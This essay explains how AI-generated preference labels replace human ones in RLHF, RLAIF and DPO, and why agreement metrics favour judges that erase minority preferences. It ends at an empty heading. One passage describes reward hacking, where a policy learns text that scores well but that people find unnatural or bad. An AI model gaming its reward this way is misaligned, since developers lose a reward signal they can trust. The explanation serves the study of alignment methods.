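# AI-generated preference labels and human disagreement: when language models stand in for human raters

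## How AI-generated preference labels replace human ones

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then to imitate examples of good answers. After that, it learns from comparisons in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. That mark, called a preference label, becomes training data. The raters were people when developers first trained models this way, but now developers often use another language model instead.

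On many prompts, replacing a human labeller with a language model raises no special difficulty. If one answer adds up a restaurant bill correctly and the other gets it wrong, a competent labeller of either kind should pick the correct one. But people disagree about whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and nobody is mistaken. A person choosing between an answer that favours concerts and one that favours recordings expresses their own taste. It is much less clear whose taste a language model's choice reflects, yet that choice still helps shape how the trained model answers everyone who asks.

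### Training on human preferences

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Suppose the music question is among the training prompts. The model, which has already learned from example answers, produces two candidates. A rater reads both and picks one. Developers repeat this tens of thousands of times and use the resulting labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They usually build it out of a pre-trained language model, taking off the final layer that predicts words and putting in its place one that produces a score. Training then adjusts the scores until the answers that raters chose tend to come out above the answers they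 rejected. (A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links the gap between two scores to the probability that a rater prefers one answer.)

The raters are no longer needed after this point. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scores well. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy's word choices move away from those of the starting model. Without a penalty like this, the policy can learn to write text that scores well but that people find unnatural or bad, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

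### Putting a model in the rater's chair

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can keep this whole training process and change only the source of the labels. In the version that Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the labels came from PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had learned to follow instructions but had no special training as a rater.

The labelling prompt opens with a preamble that explains the task. The short version is essentially the question of which answer is better, while the long version resembles the guidelines that human raters get and defines qualities such as coherence and accuracy. A few worked examples may follow. The conversation and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2, come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=" so that the model fills in the number.

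A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2", which stood for the two answers, and rescaled them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, for instance 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, whereas a hard label would record only that the first answer won. The reward model can train on the soft label directly, and it learns a smaller gap between the answers' scores from 0.6 than from 0.95. The 0.6 describes how one model's probability divides between two tokens, and nothing in the procedure makes it a forecast that 60 people in 100 would prefer the first answer.

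The labeller can also reason before giving a label. Lee and colleagues first prompted the model to explain which answer was better and why. They then included that explanation in a second prompt and asked for the number of the better answer.

A language model's preference can also change with the order of the answers. To measure this position bias, Lee and colleagues had models compare each pair of text summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that picked the same position both times had changed which summary it preferred. The largest version of PaLM 2 did this in 18% of pairs, nearly always picking the first position, while the smallest did it in 56% and leaned towards the second. The remedy is to label every pair in both orders and average the results.

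Averaging a labeller's scores over both answer orders removes its bias towards one position. But a label near 0.5 may then reflect either a balanced comparison or no real comparison, which matters for contested questions. Suppose a labeller gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first. Each answer gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so its averaged label is 0.5. A labeller that found the two answers evenly matched in either order would produce the same label.

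### Other ways to use AI feedback

RLAIF began with a more elaborate procedure. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Instead, they wrote 16 principles in plain English, which they called the "constitution".

In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The developers then instruct it to criticise its answer using one randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the main experiments, they run this cycle four times per prompt. They then train a fresh model on the rewrites, without using any comparisons.

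In the second phase, that model produces pairs of answers, and an AI labeller chooses between them using another randomly drawn principle. Under one such principle, the labeller picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 harmlessness labels this way and mixed them with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so even this prominent early example of AI feedback relied partly on human raters. The rest of the pipeline, from reward model to policy, was ordinary RLHF.

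Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the labeller answered straight away, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on a set of test questions. When it reasoned first, it usually named a winner before giving its probabilities, which were then close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a verdict of 0.98 entered training as 0.6. This worked as an engineering fix, but the 0.6 came from the limit and gave no information about whether people would have found the choice close.

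Direct scoring removes the need for a reward model. In Lee and colleagues' version, the AI labeller rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is being trained. The developers again use the labeller's probabilities: if it puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5. They then rescale the score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the policy's reward. A reward model learns from answers the policy gave at the start, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes, whereas a general-purpose labeller can score whatever the policy currently writes. Direct scoring is pointwise, meaning that the labeller judges each answer on its own, rather than pairwise. If the case for concerts scores 8 and the case for recordings scores 7, the rewards push the policy towards concerts even though no human or machine has compared the two answers directly.

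Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also skips the reward model, but it does so by training the policy directly on a fixed collection of labelled pairs. Training makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Liu and colleagues show that the method follows from the same objective as RLHF, including the drift penalty, if the usual assumptions about preferences hold.

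DPO works equally well with human or AI labels, and much open research uses AI labels. A common source is UltraFeedback, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how a widely used edition turns these scores into pairs by labeling the top-scoring answer "chosen" and one of the other three, drawn at random, "rejected". These labels don't show how far apart the two scores were.

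### Why developers make the switch

The most obvious reason to use AI labels is that they cost less. Lee and colleagues estimated about $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $6,000 with AI and $67,000 with human raters. These are rough 2023 prices. The AI figure includes the model's reasoning and a second run with the responses in reversed order, while the human figure covers only reading about 300 words at a commercial rate. Neither includes the cost of training raters, hiring experts or setting up the AI labeller.

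Speed matters at least as much in practice. A developer who wants to change what the model is rewarded for can rewrite the labelling prompt and relabel the data, but with human raters they would have to collect the labels again. Bai and colleagues gave this as one of their motives. The results have also encouraged others to use AI labels, because on some tasks people like models trained on them about as much as models trained on human labels.

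Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. This makes AI labels easier to start with, but also more likely to push a model systematically in an unintended direction.

"Noise" in human labels can mean a tired rater clicking the wrong box or two attentive raters disagreeing about concerts. On a contested question, much of the consistency a developer gains from AI labels may come from removing such disagreement, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels were for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of preference training in general, arguing that it fits the average preference and treats the differences between people as noise when they are part of the signal.

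In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that AI-generated data became workable in post-training only once models of GPT-4's class arrived. He says developers now use language models throughout post-training to write prompts and answers, supply preference labels and filter the results.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research writing, used four open preference datasets. Language models had rated the two larger ones, UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) and the Tülu 3 mixture (270,000), while people had rated HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer datasets supplied 7,000 and 22,000 pairs after the researchers dropped ties and limited HelpSteer3 to certain subjects. These four datasets suited one study and may not be representative. Developers often keep their preference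 data private, so the proportions of AI and human labels behind commercial models are unknown. Liu and colleagues note that many systems keep some human supervision as an anchor for quality.

### Questions without a right answer

Developers use preference labels because much of what they want from a model can't be checked against a correct answer. The RLHF Book lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, part of Lambert's course, gives as examples which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder. Raters are likely to differ on such questions.

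In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) call the clearest cases no-consensus questions, meaning questions that have more than one valid answer and on which human raters are likely to disagree. The music question comes from the benchmark they built to study such cases. The benchmark also covers other matters of taste, moral dilemmas, disputes over what caused an accident, ambiguous sentences, open scientific problems such as whether parallel universes exist, political controversies and points of etiquette. Where they had counts of how people answered, they generally kept a question only if no answer had drawn more than 70% of the raters. Six of the ten datasets, including the one with the music question, have no such counts, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that people disagree about live music.

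When people disagree on a question, an AI label can be biased even if it matches the majority's preference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased wherever the labeller's probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability. If 60 people in 100 prefer one answer and the AI labeller picks it 95 times in 100, its labels favour the majority's answer but are still heavily biased.

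That definition assumes a model should match the human split, which is only one view of what it should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three views, and each would lead to a different label for the music pair.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. An answer that argues only for concerts and one that argues only for recordings fall short equally, so the fitting label is a tie, and an answer that set out both cases should beat either of them. The existing pipeline may already favor such answers to the extent that raters like balance. The weakness of this approach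 is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they include too many, the model will give false balance to views that do not deserve it.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully take up a particular perspective on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalisation, where the perspective is that of a single user. Instead of just "first answer better", a label would then need to specify for whom the answer is better. For example, an answer suggesting a concert might be better for someone who loves crowds, and one suggesting a recording for someone who cannot bear them. Developers would still have to decide which perspectives to allow, and defining a perspective too broadly (e.g. "older listeners") invites stereotypes.

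A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. Its training labels should therefore match the split in that population, so if 60 people in 100 prefer the answer "concerts", the label for it should be 0.6. The tie that suited Overton pluralism would be an error here. Developers also have to choose the population, which is hard for a general-purpose chatbot. The model would reproduce widespread harmful opinions in proportion too, unless developers also set limits on what counts as reasonable. A soft label can represent the split, but its value would have to come from a count of people's answers or from a model that can predict that count.

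## The evidence that AI labels match human labels, and what agreement scores leave out

The usual case for AI labels rests on whether the labeller picks the answer a person picked and whether people like the trained model. AI labels do well on both checks, which are simpler than matching the split among human raters and don't test for it.

### People like models trained on AI labels about as much

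Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest training comparison. Their PaLM 2 models are long outdated, but the design isolates the effect of the label source well. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that the large version of PaLM 2 gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy built on the smallest version of PaLM 2. People compared the outputs of these policies with each other and with those of a baseline model that had no preference training.

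Evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, and the RLHF model's summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred RLAIF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful conversation. For harmless conversation, they judged each answer separately and rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

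Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and evaluators may favour length, but both models still did better after the researchers corrected for it. On these tasks, evaluators detected no loss from using the cheaper AI labels instead of human labels.

But the AI labels may have helped only because they came from a much more capable model than the one in training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on open models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. In popular training recipes of the time, a policy first imitated example answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on preference pairs labelled by the stronger GPT-4. When GPT-4 wrote the example answers instead, imitation alone matched or beat this full recipe for every base model tested. Training on GPT-4's preference labels after that imitation step added little or nothing.

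The paper illustrates a possible reason with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among 100 actions of known quality. The weak policy's choices cluster around the 40th percentile and the stronger model's around the 80th. Preference labels can only compare actions the weak policy tries, so they rarely include the best ones, and imitating the stronger model improves the policy more.

This objection doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller of the same size as the policy, and evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. When they used direct scoring for helpful conversation, the labeller was the same model that training started from, and the trained version won 66% of comparisons, so a more capable labeller can't account for that gain. Lee and colleagues also asked people to judge the results, whereas Sharma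 and colleagues used the same model to label the training pairs and to evaluate the final policies, so their results show what GPT-4 or Claude preferred. They also warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, because people may find a detailed, insightful answer much easier to recognise than to write.

Win rates pose a different problem for contested questions because they don't show which evaluators preferred which answers. Lee and colleagues asked evaluators to rank answers without ties and reported averages over all prompts, and none of the three tasks was designed to cover questions without a consensus. A 50% win rate between two policies could mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half of the evaluators reliably prefer one and half the other.

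### Models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other

The more recent *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares the labels themselves, using 100 texts from each of 14 published political-science studies. Thirteen language models and three human coders decided whether each text fit a category, for instance whether a speech was about taxes or used emotive rhetoric. This is simpler than choosing between two answers, but it raises the same question of whether models can replace people. The coders were the researchers themselves, all PhD students. They followed the same written instructions as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases.

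The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, the average alpha between the coders was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the average between the coders was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. This strengthens the case for AI labels considerably, because the human raters a developer replaces may well be crowd workers rather than attentive specialists.

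To measure how well models match humans on texts that people label differently, Nakamura and colleagues held out one coder at a time, sorted the texts by whether the other two coders agreed, and compared each model's labels with the held-out coder's. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they disagreed. In the remaining studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

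The models' 66% agreement with the held-out coder is for cases in which the other two coders disagree. Because there are three coders and the labels are yes or no, the held-out coder's label is always the majority label in these cases. The 66% is therefore the share in which a model gave the majority's label, and a model that always did so would have scored 100%. The other two coders average 50% by this measure, because exactly one of them matches the held-out coder each time. So even where agreement drops sharply, the models outscore an individual human on average.

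The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people. The researchers used a measure that is 0 when all 13 models give the same label and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, the measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not, which is close to the 0.26 that a split of 11 models against 2 would give. Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a text is contested, but it seems to understate how much people disagree.

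Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and vague instructions, and that a model that differs from a human coder needn't be wrong. When they rewrote the instructions for one of the studies, agreement among the human coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved as well. This is good evidence for coding tasks, where researchers can decide what a category includes. It applies poorly to matters of taste, such as whether concerts are better than recordings, because clearer instructions could settle those only by specifying the answer.

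Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found a similar drop for ratings of conversation. Their dataset, UPHELD, contains dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Language models wrote alternative next turns, and five people rated how closely each matched the original turn in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable reply. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

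The researchers then checked how often an LLM judge gave the five raters' most common score. On a five-point scale, the judge's agreement with that score was 0.34 when only two raters had given it, 0.38 when three or four had, and 0.63 when all five had. A judge that answered yes or no agreed more often in all three cases, with agreement of about 0.76, 0.80 and 0.93.

Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a measure of how difficult an item is, which is only partly convincing. The five-point judge missed more than a third of the scores on which people were unanimous, so it also has trouble with items that people agree on. When only two of five raters gave the winning score, a judge that "missed" it may have matched one of the other three. People can also disagree about a question that each of them finds easy to answer.

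### Why always siding with the majority scores better than a person does

Suppose 60% of people prefer the answer that favours concerts and 40% prefer the one that favours recordings. Two people drawn at random both prefer the concert answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both prefer the recording answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. A judge that always chooses the concert answer agrees with a randomly drawn person 60% of the time. The judge therefore gets a higher agreement score than a human rater, even though it never chooses the answer that 40% of people prefer.

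The same happens with any uneven split. If a share *p* of people prefers the majority answer, two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², while a judge that always picks the majority answer agrees with a person with probability *p*. The difference, (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), is zero when people are unanimous or evenly divided. It is largest at 75/25, where two people agree 62.5% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 75% of the time.

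A judge that reproduced the split by choosing concerts at random 60% of the time would agree with a person 52% of the time, as another person would. A judge that always chose concerts would agree 60% of the time. In general, a judge that chooses concerts with probability *q* agrees with a random person at a rate of 0.4 + 0.2*q*, which rises until *q* reaches 1. So a developer who keeps the labeller with the highest agreement is selecting for one that always takes the majority's side.

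| Who labels the 60/40 questions | Agreement with a random person | Score against the majority's answer | Minority answers chosen in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person | 52% | 60% | 40 |
| A judge that reproduces the split | 52% | 60% | 40 |
| A judge that always sides with the majority | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| A judge that always sides with the minority | 40% | 0% | 100 |

When a test set mixes questions people agree on with questions that divide them, an overall agreement score makes it very hard to see how the judge handles the second kind. Suppose everyone agrees on 80 questions and people split 60/40 on another 20, and the judge gets all 80 right. It then agrees with a random person 92% of the time if it always sides with the majority on the other 20, and 88% of the time if it always sides with the minority, so its answers to the contested questions can change its score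 by at most four points. *Beyond correlation* (2024), a study of automatic evaluation, raises the same concern about correlation scores. It argues that a single overall figure can obscure important discrepancies in machine labels, and it separates the data by how uncertain the human labels are.

### What benchmarks remove before anyone computes a score

Many benchmarks collect several human labels for each item, keep the majority's choice as the correct answer and discard the rest, so they never compare the AI judge with individual people. If 60 of 100 people prefer one response and 40 prefer the other, the benchmark counts the minority's choice as wrong and gives full marks to a judge that always picks the majority's.

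Such scores are also hard to interpret. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people disagree with the majority label too, so even a person wouldn't score 100%. A person's score depends on the task, and without knowing it, nobody can tell whether an AI judge's 70% is good or poor. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when an item may have several correct ratings, how researchers collect and combine human ratings affects which judge they select and what they conclude about the models it evaluates.

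Researchers can also lose the disagreement earlier, when they decide which items to include. Subasic and colleagues made several such choices, all reasonable for measuring conversational quality. When they added data from a public site where people vote between two chatbot answers, they used the more popular answer as the reference, provided there was a clear winner. For their own dialogues, they favoured tasks such as explaining how to make a Caesar salad over questions such as what kind of salad someone likes, because the latter have many valid answers. They also considered asking raters which of two replies was more reasonable, but switched to a yes-or-no rating of each reply after raters in a pilot study struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently. On a question with no consensus, a preference label records that same choice between two reasonable replies.

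Lee and colleagues made similar choices when they measured how often their AI labeller agreed with people. For summaries, they kept only the pairs on which the human rater had expressed high confidence. They also rounded the soft labels, so that a 0.6 and a 0.99 for the first answer both counted as choosing it. The confidence filter removes close calls, though not necessarily contested ones, since someone can be entirely sure that concerts are better. But each pair came with a single person's rating, so the data couldn't have shown a split in any case. (The filter applied only to this measurement, and the reward models trained on the full data.)

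### What the alternative annotator test fixes

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a fairer way to decide whether a model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model's labels and that person's labels agree with those of the remaining people. The researchers count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Because human labels cost more, they subtract 0.1 from the person's share for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The model beats the person if its share is significantly higher than this reduced share, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the people.

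This deals with the problem of the unknown ceiling, because the model is compared with real people rather than an imaginary perfect rater. It also gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score that needs interpreting. The results are fairly encouraging for AI labels. Across ten datasets and six models, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with at least one way of prompting it.

The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations between a user and different language models. Of the ten datasets, it is the closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the majority label there 68% of the time, and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, yet GPT-4o beat none of the three experts. This result is only weak evidence, because the dataset has just 120 items with about two experts on each. Still, the finding that models can usually replace people comes mostly from other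 kinds of task.

The test doesn't protect minority views, however. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories and the test counts matches, the best possible judge is one that always gives the majority's label. To see why, imagine that ten people divide six to four in favour of concerts and the judge chooses concerts:

- Leave out one of the six, and the others divide five to four. The judge and the left-out person both agree with five of them, so they tie.
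- Leave out one of the four, and the others divide six to three. The judge agrees with six of them and the left-out person with three, so the judge wins.

The judge never loses, but if it had chosen recordings, it would have lost to each of the six and tied with each of the four. A judge that reproduced the split over many such questions would therefore do worse than one that always sided with the majority.

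If the judge may answer with a number, and the test measures distance instead of counting matches, then by the same theorem the best answer becomes the average human label. If concerts are coded as 1 and recordings as 0, that average is 0.6, the soft label that matches the split. A judge that gave this answer would be closer to the remaining nine people than any left-out person is, whereas a judge that answered 1 would only tie with the six who prefer concerts. So the test favors the majority because researchers ask for a single choice and count matches, which they could change.

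For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from minority groups, or to items that a single rater flags as offensive. This can stop a majority from outvoting the people a hateful remark targets. But someone has to decide whose labels deserve more weight, and the judge still gives one label per item. Calderon and colleagues also note that models are less likely to pass when people disagree a lot, because it is then a matter of luck who agrees better with the rest. A failure may therefore indicate that the question is contested, but a model can pass without representing the people who disagreed.

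The successor to this test, AltRA-Test, drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, the model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than about 10%. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt.

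In many of the passing cases, the model even increased the panel's agreement. This helps if the people were making careless mistakes, but on the music question it would again mean losing some of the preference for recordings. Three random people agree in 52% of their pairings. If the judge that always chooses concerts replaces one of them, it agrees with each of the other two 60% of the time, which raises the average to about 57%. The panel looks more reliable because the judge never chooses recordings, as the person it replaced might have.

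Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that training and evaluation usually need one target per item, so the signal that raters share is what matters, and they recommend the test only where human agreement is at least fair. This argument has a weakness for preference labels, because the single target could be a soft label, such as 0.6, instead of one winner.

They say that their test is not sufficient when the aim is to represent different perspectives, because a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group. They suggest running it separately within each group, for example by age or gender, which would reveal a model that agrees with younger raters but not with older ones. Testing by age would help much less if people of every age divide 60/40 over live music, because the judge that always chooses concerts would do well in each group.

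## Why people disagree when they rate answers

Whether an AI label should keep a 60/40 split depends on why people split. The 40 who chose the answer about recordings may prefer recordings, or they may have misread the question or picked at random because the form required a choice. A label that drops their choice loses a real preference in the first case but mostly removes noise in the other two.

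### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why raters disagree, using two datasets with several human labels for each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and either judged one answer slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Most of the prompts came from real users.

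A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one rater found the first answer significantly better while another found the second significantly better.

Zhang and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which is interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha but gives large disagreements more weight. MultiPref's scale has five options, from "first answer significantly better" to "second answer significantly better". The measure squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between opposite ends of the scale, which are four steps apart, counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so raters agreed more than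 they would by chance, but not by much.

Four raters can disagree about a pair even when most people prefer the same answer, so the 39% is not the share of pairs on which people are evenly divided. If 90% of people prefer one answer and nobody declares a tie, four random raters will all agree only about 66% of the time, and about a third of such pairs will show some disagreement. If the split is 60/40, four raters will all agree about 16% of the time. A vote of three to one is common in both cases (about 30% and 50% of the time), so four labels can reveal a disagreement but give little information about its size.

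The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed fairly well (alpha of 0.68 and 0.62). The percentages below add up to about 160% in each dataset because one pair can have several causes. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
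|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two layouts for comparing regional styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
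| Technical depth | An explanation of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two replies that push back on a hostile question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to list "acceptable" physical punishments for a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability | Attempting a garbled sum or calling it impossible | 4% | 4% |

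The necklace question in the first row has no consensus answer, since some people like gold and some like silver. But neither response picks a metal. The long one lists factors to consider, and the short one says that it depends on personal preference. The raters disagreed about how much they wanted to read. So even when a prompt invites a difference of opinion, the labels may reflect a disagreement about something else.

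Length, format and unclear tasks account for far more of the disagreement than anything moral. The rows about safety and refusals come closest to conflicting values, and they matter in MultiPref but hardly appear in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains most of that difference. Even these rows concern how an assistant should respond to dubious requests. None of the ten causes is a clash of opinions in which the two answers argue for opposite sides of a controversy. A model may therefore handle disputes about length well and disputes about values badly, or the other way round, and results from these datasets can't show which.

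Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve individual preferences, not rater error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about variation in human labels, takes this to mean that pure annotation error explains less than 25% of them. It defines annotation errors as labels that people give for invalid reasons, which better training, guidelines or interfaces could often prevent.

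The evidence for that figure is weaker than it looks. The list has no row for mistakes by the raters, such as careless clicks. Its "errors" row covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, which some raters miss or mind less than others. If one answer is long and the other short, a random click on the short one looks the same as a preference for short answers. The coding shows that most disagreements have a sensible possible explanation, but not that the raters had it in mind.

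### Ratings without a settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take this worry much further in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers should ask whether people's ratings express preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers often correlated only weakly. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a "90% survival rate" than when they hear of a "10% mortality rate".

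This matters for the music question because very different populations can produce the same 60/40 split:

- Sixty people in 100 always prefer concerts and 40 always prefer recordings.
- Everyone is torn, and each person picks concerts 60% of the time depending on their mood.
- Twenty people prefer concerts and the other 80 have no opinion and answer at random, which adds 40 votes to each side.

One label per person isn't enough to distinguish these populations. Asking everyone again would help a lot, because people would repeat their first answer 100% of the time in the first population, 52% in the second and 60% in the third. A soft label of 0.6 describes the vote correctly in all three, but the first is the only one where it describes two camps that a model might fail to represent.

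Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of instability in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where one person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four were signs of confusion, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

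These cases give less support to the paper's larger claim, that such failures are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment. The researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common inconsistency is. Also, 18 of the 44 involved greetings and similar pleasantries, and only four involved contested values. Every non-attitude came from a pleasantry or a factual question. (This pattern is partly built in, since the researchers decided what was a non-attitude by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content.)

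On contested questions, the researchers found that people's judgments changed with the consideration they had in mind. One person rated a neutral reply to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could reasonably be read as balanced or as evasive. It would be odd to call either rating noise, but a developer who collected only one would be misled about how firmly this person held it.

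The paper uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. According to the abstract, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, though both figures need qualifying.

PluriHarms measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. Someone who considers one prompt about self-harm dangerous and another innocent will look inconsistent, even if they would give exactly the same ratings a year later.

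The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about half that gap, or roughly 6.6 points. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters, in which the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the panels came from the consistent half and on 11 when they came from the other half. It doesn't explain how these counts lead to the 18.6% figure for flipped verdicts.

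The gap also suggests that this filter carries a risk, because the raters it removes are the more permissive ones. If some of them draw finer distinctions between prompts, a filter meant to improve data quality would remove their point of view from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Their more direct test is more convincing. They found three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same thing. So most ratings were fairly steady, but a sizeable minority depended heavily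 on wording.

### How the question creates disagreement

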